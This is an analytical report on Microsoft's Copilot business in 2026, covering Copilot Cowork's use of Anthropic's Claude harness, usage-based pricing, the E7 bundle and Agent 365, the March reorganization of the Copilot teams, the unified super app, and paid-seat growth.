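Microsoft wrote in *Copilot Cowork*, its post announcing the product, that it had integrated "the technology behind Claude Cowork". Spataro told Kahn that Copilot Cowork uses both the Claude model, for reasoning, and the same "agentic harness" as Claude Cowork. A harness is the software that lets a model use tools and limits what it can do with them. If Claude needs last quarter's sales figures, for example, the harness opens the spreadsheet, passes the contents to Claude, and can require the user's approval before Claude changes anything.

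Microsoft supplied the cloud environment where the tasks run, the security controls its customers already used, and a connection through Work IQ to employees' mail, chats and files. It had already offered Claude in Copilot's Researcher since September 2025, so the harness was the more important addition. On the same day, Microsoft also brought Claude to Copilot's main chat window for customers in Frontier, its early-access program (*Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents*, 2026).

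### How Copilot Cowork carries out a task

Microsoft said Cowork could, for example, tidy a calendar, prepare for a customer meeting, research a company and plan a product launch. To prepare for a customer meeting, a sales manager might ask Cowork for everything needed by Thursday. Cowork searches the manager's emails, Teams conversations, past meetings and files for material about the customer, and makes a plan. It might plan to analyze the customer's orders in Excel, write a briefing document, make a slide deck and reserve time in the manager's calendar to prepare.

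Cowork then works through the plan in a sandbox, an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud, so the manager can close the laptop. If the request is unclear, it prompts the manager to clarify. At checkpoints, the manager can review the progress, change the plan or pause it. Cowork shows its proposed changes, such as moving a meeting, and makes them only after the manager approves. The finished documents and a draft email to the customer are in Microsoft 365, where colleagues can edit the documents.

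The approvals are better at preventing unwanted actions than at catching mistakes. A manager will probably notice a proposal to cancel the wrong meeting, but may miss a wrong number on the ninth slide of a presentation. Microsoft wrote that it was easy to have a dozen tasks running at once, but someone who does this also has a dozen sets of results to check.

### How it differed from Claude Cowork

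The two products had the same harness and Anthropic's models in March 2026, but a buyer would have found them quite different.

| | Claude Cowork | Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | In an app on the user's Mac or Windows PC, with the model in Anthropic's data centers | In Microsoft's cloud, within the customer's Microsoft 365 environment |
| What it can reach | Folders the user shares, plus other services through connectors and the browser | The mail, meetings, chats and files the employee has permission to open in Microsoft 365 |
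| Who administers it | Mostly the user; organizations had a single on-off switch | The employer's IT department, through its existing Microsoft 365 policies |
| Audit records | None for Cowork's activity | Actions and outputs are auditable |
| Price | From $20 a month | Requires Microsoft 365 Copilot, at $30 per user per month on top of Microsoft 365 |
| Who could get it | Anyone with a paid Claude plan | A few selected customers, then members of Frontier |

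Spataro told Kahn that running in the cloud was "a feature, not a bug". Cloud operation let a task continue when the employee's computer was off and kept company files off individual laptops, but it also made Copilot Cowork less useful to people who worked mostly outside Microsoft 365. VentureBeat (2026) suggested that Claude Cowork would suit start-ups, creative agencies and others who use a mix of programs, while large companies already relying on Outlook and Teams would find Microsoft's version easier to approve.

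VentureBeat also wrote that Claude Cowork "simply cannot access" an employee's full Microsoft 365 data. This overstated the lasting difference between the products. By June Microsoft was testing Copilot Cowork against Claude Cowork with a Microsoft 365 connector, which gives Claude access to much of the same information. Microsoft's advantage then depended on how well each agent found the right material and how much an employer trusted each with it.

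### From preview to general release

Microsoft opened Copilot Cowork to Frontier members on 30 March. Members had to allow Anthropic to process their data, and customers in the European Union had to turn this on themselves, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*. Microsoft made the product generally available on 16 June. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) said that more than half of the Fortune 500 was already using the agent and that it was the fastest-growing feature in Frontier's history.

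Microsoft (2026) raised the Fortune 500 figure to nearly 80% at its Ignite conference in November. Like the company's earlier claims about Copilot, this figure counts organizations rather than users. The drugmaker Lilly provides a more useful figure of more than 5,000 monthly Copilot Cowork users.

At general release, Cowork was off by default, and a customer's administrators had to enable it. Administrators could choose who got access and set spending limits for the organization, groups and individuals. Cowork's activity appeared in the audit log, and companies could search that activity for legal cases, which put Microsoft well ahead of Anthropic on record-keeping. Data loss prevention, which stops employees or software from sending out sensitive information, was not ready yet, so companies with strict rules on confidential data had a reason to wait.

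### Seat fees plus usage charges

Microsoft started charging for usage on the day of general release. Only organizations that had already used Cowork in Frontier got a grace period, which ended on 1 July. This was a quick change from March, when Spataro told Kahn that customers wanted to pay per user. VentureBeat had also expected Cowork to come as an addition to the Copilot licence.

Customers still need that licence, but they also pay for each task in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each. The price of a task depends on how much Cowork uses the model, how much company information it retrieves, how often it uses tools and how long it runs. Customers who commit to an amount in advance get a discount.

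The following example assumes a firm with 100 Copilot seats at $30 each, where a light task costs 50 credits, a medium one 200 and a heavy one 1,000. Real prices vary with the task.

| Employees | Cowork tasks per person each month | Monthly seat fees | Monthly usage charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | None | $2,400 | $0 |
| 15 | 10 light and 5 medium | $450 | $225 |
| 5 | 20 heavy | $150 | $1,000 |
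| Total: 100 | | $3,000 | $1,225 |

Cowork raises the firm's bill by 41%, and five people account for most of the increase. Each of them costs $230 a month, compared with $30 for a colleague who never opens Cowork. The extra spending may be worthwhile if a heavy task replaces a day's work, but the firm can no longer calculate its bill from its headcount alone. Althoff's two-hour session, which cost about $100, would have used roughly 10,000 credits.

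In June, Microsoft reported that Copilot Cowork cost 30% to 40% less per prompt than Claude Cowork. Its own staff had run 125 tests with 12 prompts about work data, using the same Claude model in both products. They priced Claude Cowork at the rates Anthropic charges developers, so the result doesn't apply to someone who stays within the allowance of a $20 Claude subscription. It is more relevant to large companies that pay for what they use, but they would need to repeat the test with their own tasks.

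At Ignite, Microsoft cited a report by the research firm GigaOm that put Copilot's cost 84% below Claude's for an "everyday user" and 68% below for an "advanced user". Everyday users would benefit most from the seat fee, which covers chat and work in the Office programs without extra charges. Microsoft said it would keep moving features from usage charges into the seat fee.

### How fast usage-based billing has grown

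On 28 October, Nadella told investors that the number of Copilot customers consuming credits had grown by more than 75% in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). That quarter, July to September, was the first full one after Cowork's general release.

This is evidence that more organizations were willing to pay for usage, but Nadella didn't say how many customers there were or how much they spent. The grace period for Frontier customers also ended on the first day of the quarter, so some of the new customers may have been using Cowork for months and only then started to receive bills.

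The figure isn't a count of Cowork customers either, because Microsoft also charges credits for other things. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing* that customers whose own agents get data through Work IQ's programming interface have also paid in credits since 16 June.

Hood expected office customers to adopt usage-based pricing more slowly than programmers had. On GitHub, credit consumption from agent features had more than doubled. Nadella said Microsoft wanted customers to understand when the seat was enough and when to pay for usage, because overbuying would help nobody.

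Microsoft has nevertheless made it easier for customers to start paying for usage. Millward reports that from 1 December Microsoft would turn on usage-based billing by default for Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, the version for organizations with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits, or $40, per user per month. A firm with 100 seats at the $21 list price pays $2,100 a month, and could owe up to another $4,000 in usage charges under the default limit. Customers can lower the limit, or set it to zero to avoid usage charges.

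Microsoft also plans to show Cowork and other usage-billed products to people with a Copilot licence from the end of January 2027, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*. Employees who see Cowork may ask for access. If the number of paying customers jumps early in 2027, these new settings will be part of the reason.

### The E7 bundle and Agent 365

Along with Copilot Cowork, Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 E7, a plan that went on sale on 1 May for $99 per user per month. It combines four products that customers can also buy separately, and Kahn lists their individual prices.

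| Product | What it provides | Monthly price per user |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5 | The Office programs and related services, with advanced security and compliance tools | $60 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The paid AI assistant | $30 |
| Agent 365 | Monitoring and control of AI agents | $15 |
| Entra Suite | Control over who can use which programs and networks | $12 |
| Total, bought separately | | $117 |
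| Microsoft 365 E7 | All of the above | $99 |

The E7 bundle saves $18, or 15%, for a customer who wants everything in it. A company that already pays $90 for E5 and Copilot can add the other two products for $9 instead of $27. If it doesn't need them, E7 is more expensive. The saving is smaller for customers who already get a discount on Copilot. With 40% off Copilot, the separate products cost $105, so E7 saves $6 at its list price.

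E7 gives Microsoft a way to raise the low share of users with paid Copilot seats, because everyone on the plan has Copilot. But a company that has bought Copilot for only a few people would pay much more to move everyone to E7. A company with 1,000 E5 seats and 33 Copilot seats pays $60,990 a month at list price, while E7 for all 1,000 employees would cost $99,000, or 62% more. It might start by buying E7 only for its 33 Copilot users, which would add $297 a month. E7 includes the licence that Cowork requires, but Cowork's usage charges are extra.

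Agent 365, which also went on sale on 1 May, gives a company's IT and security staff one place to see which agents are running, what they can reach and what they have done. It extends Microsoft's tools for managing employees' accounts, devices and data to agents, including agents from other companies. Spataro told Kahn that an agent with an email address gets spam and can reply to it, so it needs protection from phishing as a person does.

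In Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, Althoff wrote that customers had registered tens of millions of agents in two months of testing. Microsoft's internal figures suggest that many registered agents do very little. Agent 365 listed more than 500,000 agents at the company, and agents produced more than 65,000 responses a day for employees, or about one response per agent every eight days. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how much work they do, though a company may still want to know about idle agents because they can keep their access to files.

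At Ignite, Microsoft said it was connecting Agent 365 to more outside platforms, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft can therefore sell Agent 365 to companies that prefer a rival's agent. If a company manages Claude with Agent 365, Microsoft earns up to $15 a month for each employee who uses Claude.

### Why Microsoft sells a rival's technology

On 18 November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure and to contract for up to one gigawatt more (Anthropic, 2025). Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to BTW Media's *Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic forge landmark AI partnership*. Microsoft also agreed to keep offering Claude in its Copilot products.

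The Azure commitment has since grown. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Azure between November 2026 and June 2033, according to its filing of 2 November 2026 for a planned stock market listing. That averages about $6.7 billion a year, or roughly 2% of Microsoft's revenue at the rate of late 2025. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google ($121.3 billion) and Amazon ($110 billion) are much larger.

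*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes Microsoft this money even if it uses less capacity. Anthropic can end the agreement only if Microsoft seriously breaches it, though it can cancel the parts that cover capacity Microsoft has not delivered. Anthropic would therefore owe the money whether or not Microsoft offered Claude in Copilot. The agreement makes the partnership more attractive, because Microsoft owns shares in Anthropic and benefits if it grows, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft needed Anthropic's harness.

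Speed is a better explanation, because using an agent that Anthropic had already developed let Microsoft announce a competing product within eight weeks of Claude Cowork's debut and put it on general sale after about five months. VentureBeat reported that some commentators on X said Microsoft was playing catch-up. Spataro didn't really dispute this. He told Kahn that Anthropic had demonstrated the value of such agents, and that "Microsoft is all about commercialization."

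Microsoft also wanted to depend less on OpenAI, in which it had invested $13 billion. Spataro said that a different model took the lead at least every 60 days. If so, a company that sells only one lab's models will often lack the best one.

### The risk of strengthening Anthropic

Copilot Cowork helps Anthropic, which is also competing for Microsoft's customers. Microsoft buys Anthropic's models for its products, so Anthropic earns money from customers it might have struggled to reach. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic gets its technology into the most widely used office suite and can still sell Claude Cowork under its own name. Employees who like Claude in Copilot may ask for Claude Cowork.

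Microsoft responds that models are interchangeable and that customers should not have to choose one lab. Althoff calls Copilot "model diverse by design", but in the spring Cowork still ran only on Anthropic's models. At general release in June, customers could choose between two versions of Claude, while only Frontier members could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Microsoft said it would soon add a cheaper model of its own, Cowork 1. Foley thinks Microsoft wants its own models to be the low-cost option across its Copilot products.

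By autumn Microsoft had more control over which company's models Copilot used. Millward reports that, according to Nadella, 90% of Copilot queries used a new automatic mode, which chooses a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost. If most users leave the choice to Copilot, Microsoft can send work to another lab's models, or its own, without asking customers to change their habits. That strengthens its position in price negotiations with Anthropic.

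Microsoft's pricing also makes it less dependent on any one model. The model is one of four things that determine what a Cowork task costs. Microsoft supplies the information retrieval and the cloud environment itself, and can charge for them whichever model a customer uses. Foley reports that Microsoft also charges when another company's agent gets Microsoft 365 data through the Work IQ API, so a customer who switched to such an agent might still pay Microsoft for part of each task.

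The harness is harder to replace than the model, because it shapes how the agent uses tools and when it stops for approval. Models aren't fully interchangeable, either. Critique, a Copilot feature released alongside Cowork in March, uses one model to draft a research report and another to review it, with models from labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. This and other additions raised the score of Copilot's Researcher tool by 13.8% on a test of such reports, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork is now available in Frontier*. If different labs' models catch different mistakes, Microsoft has good reason to offer several, but it would also lose some of that benefit if Anthropic withdrew.

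### Claude on by default in Europe

Microsoft is making Claude available to more of its customers. The default it introduced in January left out the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude in Copilot would come under Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in the region.

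Microsoft plans to turn Claude on in all of these countries on 9 December for organizations that have not made a choice. *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) describes the change for European customers, and *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) reports it for British ones.

According to ChangePilot, organizations that have blocked Claude, or allowed it only for certain people, will keep those settings under the new default. But Microsoft is removing the option to allow Claude only for Copilot in the Microsoft 365 apps. Organizations that chose that option will have Claude enabled for all their users unless an administrator changes the setting.

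The data commitment covers the EU and EFTA but not the United Kingdom, and Claude will process British customers' data in the United States, according to press reports cited by ChangePilot. A British hospital or law firm that has never checked the setting could therefore start sending data there without deciding to. Claude's use in Copilot will probably rise after 9 December, but many of the new users will not have chosen it.

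## The March 2026 reorganization of the Copilot teams

On 17 March 2026, eight days after announcing Copilot Cowork, Microsoft put its consumer and business Copilots under one leader. Until then, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, had run the consumer app as head of the Microsoft AI division. The business product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, belonged to a division under Rajesh Jha that also made Windows and Office. Nadella put Jacob Andreou, who had joined Microsoft the year before, in charge of both Copilots, and Suleyman moved to building AI models.

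| Executive | Earlier job | Job from 17 March |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Andreou | Head of product and growth at Microsoft AI, leading the consumer Copilot | The Copilot experience for consumers and businesses: design, product, growth and engineering |
| Ryan Roslansky | Chief executive of LinkedIn and head of Office | Microsoft 365 apps and the Copilot platform, with Clarke and Lamanna |
| Perry Clarke | Head of Microsoft 365's core infrastructure | The same, with Roslansky and Lamanna |
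| Charles Lamanna | Head of business applications and agents | The same, with Roslansky and Clarke |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Head of Microsoft AI, including the consumer Copilot | AI models |

All five report to Nadella and form a Copilot Leadership Team. Andreou also has a secondary ("dotted line") reporting relationship to Suleyman. Nadella did not say how Roslansky, Clarke and Lamanna would divide their work, as SAMexpert's *Microsoft's Copilot Reorganisation* points out. By June, Andreou oversaw more than 11,000 people, according to The Next Web's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*.

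### The memos and the Reuters account

Nadella and Suleyman presented the change as a matter of product design in their messages to employees that morning, which Microsoft published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Nadella wrote that AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out multi-step tasks. He wrote that joining the teams would turn "a collection of great products" into "a truly integrated system" and allow Microsoft to deliver "more coherent and competitive experiences". Suleyman wrote of the merger that "we all know this makes sense".

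Neither Nadella nor Suleyman gives a sales or usage figure or mentions weak adoption, Gemini, Claude or OpenAI. Nadella lists Copilot Cowork among Microsoft's new products but doesn't say that Anthropic helped build it. Suleyman comes closest to admitting a problem when he says that Andreou has the conviction "to make Copilot a great success", which suggests that it wasn't one yet.

The urgency comes from Reuters. Sophia and Babu reported that Microsoft was rushing to improve Copilot and "drive better adoption", and that Gemini's strong reception and agents such as Claude Cowork posed risks to its business. They attribute neither statement to Microsoft or to an unnamed source, so both are the reporters' own assessment. They also stop short of saying that the rivals caused the reorganization. (Their article gives Microsoft 365 Copilot 15 million "annual users", but Nadella had reported 15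 million paid seats.)

The figures available at the time support Reuters' reading. Only 3.3% of Microsoft 365 business seats had the paid Copilot, and the consumer app had far fewer daily users than Gemini. GeekWire also described the reorganization as a new attempt to gain traction.

Microsoft's executives have since spoken more frankly than they did in the memos. In July, Andreou told employees that his team had "stripped out what wasn't working" and that the app had to "earn the right to exist", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*. Kahn's *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (2026) reported that Nadella had realized by autumn 2025 that Microsoft's AI work needed a reset.

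A Microsoft spokesman disputed the idea that Copilot wasn't growing, telling Dotan (2026) in *The Trials of Satya Nadella* that it "just doesn't match the facts". Seat sales were indeed growing quickly, but Reuters had written that Microsoft wanted better adoption, not that adoption had stopped.

### Low adoption

The consumer app had been struggling for some time. Kahn reports that it was stuck at about 20 million weekly users around March 2025, a year after Suleyman arrived, and that a major upgrade later that year failed to get it growing. This is hard to reconcile with Nadella's statement that daily users nearly tripled in the year to January 2026. Existing users may have started opening the app more often, or the two counts may cover different things. By either account, the app remained far behind its rivals.

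Low adoption was a good reason to change how Microsoft ran Copilot, but it doesn't explain who got which job. Nadella put Andreou in charge of both the consumer Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, even though Andreou had been leading the consumer product, the weaker of the two. Suleyman had never run Microsoft 365 Copilot, so he was not responsible for its low share of paying users.

Andreou's background may explain his selection better than his results at Microsoft do. He spent eight years at Snap, where daily users rose from 80 million to more than 360 million. Growing a consumer app is similar to getting employees to open a product their employer has already paid for, but different from persuading a company to buy 10,000 seats. SAMexpert describes his entire record as consumer growth.

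### Rival agents and the timing of the plan

Nadella began his memo with the shift from chatbots to agents, which Claude Cowork had demonstrated to office workers nine weeks earlier. But he and Suleyman both wrote that they had been preparing the reorganization for longer. Nadella said they had been working towards the plan for models "for some time", and Suleyman said he had been working on a strategy to unify Copilot "in the background for a while now".

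Suleyman gave more detail in April in The Verge's *Mustafa Suleyman Microsoft AI transcription model*, calling his move "a long-held plan" and saying he had been preparing for it for up to nine months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Suleyman joins Microsoft to run Copilot and its other consumer AI products |
| Mid-2025 | Suleyman begins preparing for his new role, by his own account |
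| October 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI sign a new contract; Nadella hands over some commercial duties to work on AI |
| 6 November 2025 | Microsoft announces a superintelligence team under Suleyman |
| Mid-November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| 12 January 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Cowork |
| 12 March 2026 | Microsoft announces Jha's retirement |
| 17 March 2026 | Microsoft joins the Copilot teams |

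If Suleyman's account is right, he began planning his move before Gemini 3 or Claude Cowork existed. He has an interest in saying so, because it makes the move look like his own choice. However, Microsoft announced the superintelligence team two months before Anthropic released Cowork, which supports his account.

There is less evidence that Microsoft had long planned to merge the Copilot teams. In June 2025, around the time Suleyman says he started preparing, Microsoft put the Microsoft 365 Copilot app under Roslansky, who then reported to Jha, which kept it separate from the consumer app. Claude Cowork may therefore have hastened the merger, even if it had nothing to do with Suleyman's wish to build models.

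Another possible reason to merge the teams was that two organizations had produced similar agents under the same brand that winter. On 26 February Microsoft introduced Copilot Tasks, an agent for consumers that works in the background with its own browser, and less than two weeks later it announced Copilot Cowork for businesses. Microsoft announced both before it unified the team, although Andreou told Kahn that they showed the unified team was working as Nadella intended. Unless the teams were already cooperating, the two agents show that the separate teams could respond to competitors quickly.

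### Confusion between two Copilots

Customer confusion is the explanation closest to the official one, since Nadella promised customers something "simpler" and more coherent. Parker (2026), in *Microsoft Consolidates AI Leadership Towards a Unified Copilot Vision*, reported that customers had complained of inconsistencies between versions of Copilot. Microsoft at one point offered more than a dozen versions, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026).

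Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, admitted to Kahn that using one name for the consumer and business products had been confusing. Althoff, who is also a pilot, said the only thing worse than not having a copilot is "having more than one". His admission is better evidence than an outside critic's opinion, because he hears from customers and had no obvious reason to volunteer the mistake. It doesn't show how many sales Microsoft lost because of the confusion.

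Althoff also regretted that Microsoft had rewarded its salespeople for promoting both the basic version of its business Copilot, Copilot Chat, and the paid version, a $30 add-on, when only the paid version delivered what businesses wanted. "We got that wrong," he said. Merging the consumer and business teams does not solve this problem, because both versions were business products. Employers still have to work out what the add-on provides beyond Copilot Chat.

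### Jha's retirement

In *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes*, Jha and Nadella told employees that Jha would retire on 1 July after more than 35 years at Microsoft. Jha wrote that he and Nadella had been working on the succession "for some time". Roslansky, Clarke, Lamanna and the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, would report directly to Nadella. Three of the five members of the Copilot Leadership Team therefore got their new positions because Jha was leaving, not because of the reorganization announced five days later.

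Jha's retirement helps explain the timing, because it required Nadella to redraw the reporting lines. If Jha had stayed, combining the business and consumer teams would have meant taking Microsoft 365 Copilot away from a long-serving executive or putting the consumer app under him. But his retirement did not require Microsoft to combine the teams, and Jha gave no hint that the company would. He wrote that the priorities for Copilot were unchanged and that he wanted to keep changes minimal.

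Reorganizations are also common at Microsoft. SAMexpert counts five in two and a half years, but its list generously includes the 2023 launch of the Copilot brand and the hiring of an executive for developer tools.

### Cheaper models and less dependence on OpenAI

Both memos mention "COGS" (cost of goods sold), which here means the cost of running AI for customers. Nadella wanted the new models to reduce it, and Suleyman wrote that they would provide the savings Microsoft needed to serve AI at an "immense scale". Microsoft thus openly gave saving money as a motive, which fits a product with a fixed monthly price and costs that rise with use. If Microsoft moved half of Copilot's requests to its own models, for example, and these cost a third as much to run, its total model costs would fall by a third.

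Suleyman gave two somewhat conflicting descriptions of the goal. In the memo he promised "truly SOTA" (state-of-the-art) models as part of a mission to create superintelligence. On the same day he told CNBC, in remarks quoted by SAMexpert, that his job was to build "highly COGS-optimized" models for businesses over the next three to five years, referring to the cost of goods sold. In April 2025 he had described Microsoft's strategy as playing "a very tight second", because it is cheaper to build a model three to six months after other labs have shown how. The aim of lower-cost models looks more realistic, since he told Kahn in May 2026 that Microsoft would need two to three years to catch up with the leading labs.

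The older motive was to reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. Their previous contract barred Microsoft from training models above a certain size, and a new contract signed in October 2025 removed that limit. Suleyman attributed the change in his work to the new contract in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, a June episode of The Verge's podcast. He had told Fortune (2025) in November that Microsoft AI had been pursuing a "self-sufficiency effort" for about a year. Microsoft will lose access to OpenAI's technology in 2032, and Suleyman wants the company to be self-sufficient before 2030.

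Sophia and Babu illustrate Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI by citing OpenAI's 45% share of Microsoft's contracted revenue, but this figure concerns OpenAI as a customer that rents computing power. If Microsoft trains its own models, it will need OpenAI less as a supplier, but the risk that OpenAI cannot pay its bills will stay the same.

At Microsoft's Build conference in June, Suleyman discussed seven new models from the team for reasoning, coding, speech and images, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Cost and independence explain his new job well, but they do little to explain why Microsoft combined the Copilot teams, which it could have done without moving him.

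### Whether Suleyman lost his job or chose a new one

When Microsoft (2024) announced that it had hired Suleyman, Nadella wrote that the new division would focus on "advancing Copilot and our other consumer AI products and research". In his 2026 memo, Suleyman wrote that he had come to Microsoft with an "overriding mission" to create superintelligence, which may have been his private ambition but was not the job Nadella had announced.

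Kahn wrote that Suleyman "was stripped of" his responsibility for consumer products. Fortune later added a response from Microsoft, which said Suleyman had taken an active part in the restructuring. Dotan calls Suleyman's explanation "face-saving PR spin" and reports that nearly every current and former Microsoft executive he spoke to after Suleyman was hired in 2024 had expected the hire to fail. These sources are anonymous, and some may have lost influence when Suleyman arrived. Dotan acknowledges that Suleyman's new role is important.

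The two accounts may both be partly right. Suleyman had wanted to build large models since before the contract allowed it, and the consumer app's weak results gave Nadella a reason to let someone else run it. Suleyman's memo said he would keep supporting Andreou "to drive all areas of product strategy". But by June, The Verge's interviewer described Suleyman's consumer products as "set aside", and he responded by talking about models.

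### From two apps to one

UC Today noted that joining the teams changed nothing for customers at first. Lamanna told Kahn that the aim was "one backend, one brain" for home and work. At Build in June, Nadella promised a Copilot "super app" for that summer, combining chat, coding and a function called Autopilot (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft began moving a small group of users to the redesigned app in mid-August and presented it on 25 September, six months after the reorganization.

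The new app has three sections. Home combines chat with Copilot Cowork, and users can open and edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files without leaving the app. Code lets people build small programs, such as a dashboard or a tracker, by describing them. It uses the same technology as GitHub Copilot but is meant for employees who aren't programmers.

Autopilot is an agent that keeps working unattended. *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users give it a name, a role and a goal, and colleagues can mention it in Teams or Outlook as they would a person. A project manager could tell it to track deadlines agreed in meetings and remind people when their work is due.

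OpenAI had already released its own super app in July, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*, interprets Microsoft's app as an attempt to keep customers from switching to other companies' tools. This interpretation fits Reuters' account better than it fits the memos, though it concerns the product that came out of the reorganization and not the decision to reorganize.

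### What users gained and lost

People who used Copilot at work kept nearly all of its features, while users of the consumer app lost several. Microsoft describes the changes by type of account.

| Earlier app | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Copilot app | Access to Word, Excel, Outlook and stored files from within the app | Podcasts, group chats and Deep Research, from 18 August |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot app with a personal account | Copilot chat at no extra cost, for people without a subscription | Little beyond the familiar menus |
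| Microsoft 365 Copilot app with a work or school account | Home and the built-in Office programs in November | Little beyond the old name and icon |

Podcasts turned material into audio programs, and Deep Research compiled detailed reports. Microsoft moved most chats and images to the new app automatically, but group chats became one-to-one conversations with Copilot. Each participant kept their own messages but could no longer see the other participants' requests or the images they had made. People who used the consumer app on a phone had to download a new version.

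Microsoft had introduced some of these features less than a year before. Its October 2025 consumer update included shared chats for up to 32 people and Mico, an animated face for Copilot that changed color and put on glasses when helping users study. SAMexpert credits both to Andreou's time at Microsoft AI. Microsoft also discontinued Mico, and GeekWire grouped it with other discontinued Microsoft characters, including Clippy, the paperclip that offered unwanted help in Office.

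The cuts show that Microsoft gave priority to the enterprise product. In August, Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* that consumer users would notice most of the changes. By the autumn, even Microsoft's page for individual customers advertised Copilot as "the AI for work". This focus on work benefited people who wanted help with a spreadsheet at home, but gave those who liked making podcasts a reason to try Gemini or ChatGPT.

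The unification is also incomplete, despite the single name. A person with a work account and a personal account has to switch between them, and a colored marker shows which one is active. Employers need the app to keep work and personal data apart, because otherwise an employee could bring confidential documents into a personal chat. But this separation also prevents Copilot from combining a work calendar with a family one.

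Prices also remain complicated. Individuals now pay usage charges for the most autonomous features, as businesses do. In September, *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) gave 2 November as the date for the new billing default for small businesses, but Microsoft later postponed the change by a month.

### The additions at Ignite

On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft made Home and the built-in Office programs generally available. Spataro (2026) wrote in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Code would follow within weeks. A service for hosting the programs that employees build with Code was available immediately, so a company can keep those programs under its own control. Microsoft also added plugins for sales, customer service, finance and legal teams, areas that Anthropic's plugins for Claude Cowork had covered since January.

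Home has a single box for all requests. For a complex job, the automatic mode may suggest moving from chat to Cowork. This reduces the kind of confusion Althoff had described, because employees don't have to know which Copilot product does what. Copilot transfers the task only if the employee agrees, but the switch could raise the employer's bill because Cowork costs extra.

The Autopilot feature grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, a free agent that became popular with programmers but needs access to passwords and private data to be useful. In March Nadella said he could not release OpenClaw at Microsoft because people would consider it "launching a virus". He asked the unified Copilot team to build a version safe enough for companies. Andreou said the new organization should be judged by Autopilot, telling Kahn, "That's what a win looks like here." Eight months after the reorganization,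 Microsoft was only beginning to offer Autopilot to customers in its early-access program.

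## Copilot sales and rival office tools from April to November 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paid seats at the start of 2026 and more than 30 million by mid-year. Microsoft did not update the figure in its October results. Two weeks later, Anthropic released its own spreadsheet program, and Microsoft's shares fell again.

### Paid seats after January

On 29 April, Microsoft (2026) confirmed that Copilot had passed 20 million paid seats. On 29 July, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million and said it had added more than twice as many seats as in the previous quarter. The transcript of the 28 October call, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), contains no new total, and Millward reports that Microsoft disclosed no new user numbers.

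| Date of the results | Paid Copilot seats | Added in the quarter | Microsoft 365 business seats | Paid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 15m | Not given | Over 450m | 3.3% |
| 29 April | Over 20m | About 5m | About 457m (estimate) | 4.4% |
| 29 July | Over 30m | About 10m | About 463m (estimate) | 6.5% |
| 28 October | Not given | Not given | About 466m (estimate) | Unknown |

The later totals for business seats are estimates because Microsoft gave only growth rates, which were 6% a year in April and July and 5% in October. The share of business seats with paid Copilot almost doubled in six months, but about 93% still did not have it.

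The paid share reached about 8.6% if Microsoft added another 10 million seats between July and September, or about 7.5% if it added 5 million. Microsoft may have left the number out because additions fell after an exceptional quarter, or because it wanted investors to focus more on usage charges. Sales had probably not stalled, since the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats had grown more than eightfold in a year and Volkswagen had just announced plans to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees.

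April's results help clarify Nadella's January statement that seat additions were up more than 160%. In April he said they were up 250%, and the two percentages make more sense as growth in quarterly additions than as growth in total seats. If they described total seats, Copilot would have had about 5.8 million seats in December 2024 and 5.7 million in March 2025, so it would have gained none in between. On the quarterly reading, Microsoft added about 1.4 million seats in early 2025 and 5 million in early 2026, and the total at the end of 2024 is unknown.

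Huamani (2026), in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*, reported that Microsoft's shares rose about 9% in after-hours trading following the July results, and that investors had been looking for evidence that Azure and Copilot could eventually pay for the spending on AI. The rise can't be credited to Copilot alone, because Azure and other cloud services had grown 43% and Microsoft had kept its investment plans unchanged while competitors were raising theirs.

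### The largest customers and E7

Microsoft named much larger customers than it had in January, when its biggest example was Publicis with 95,000 seats.

| Customer | Employees or seats | Status, according to Microsoft | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Over 740,000 | Has the seats | April |
| NHS England | 505,000 | Rolling Copilot out | July |
| EY | 400,000 | Has deployed the E7 bundle | July |
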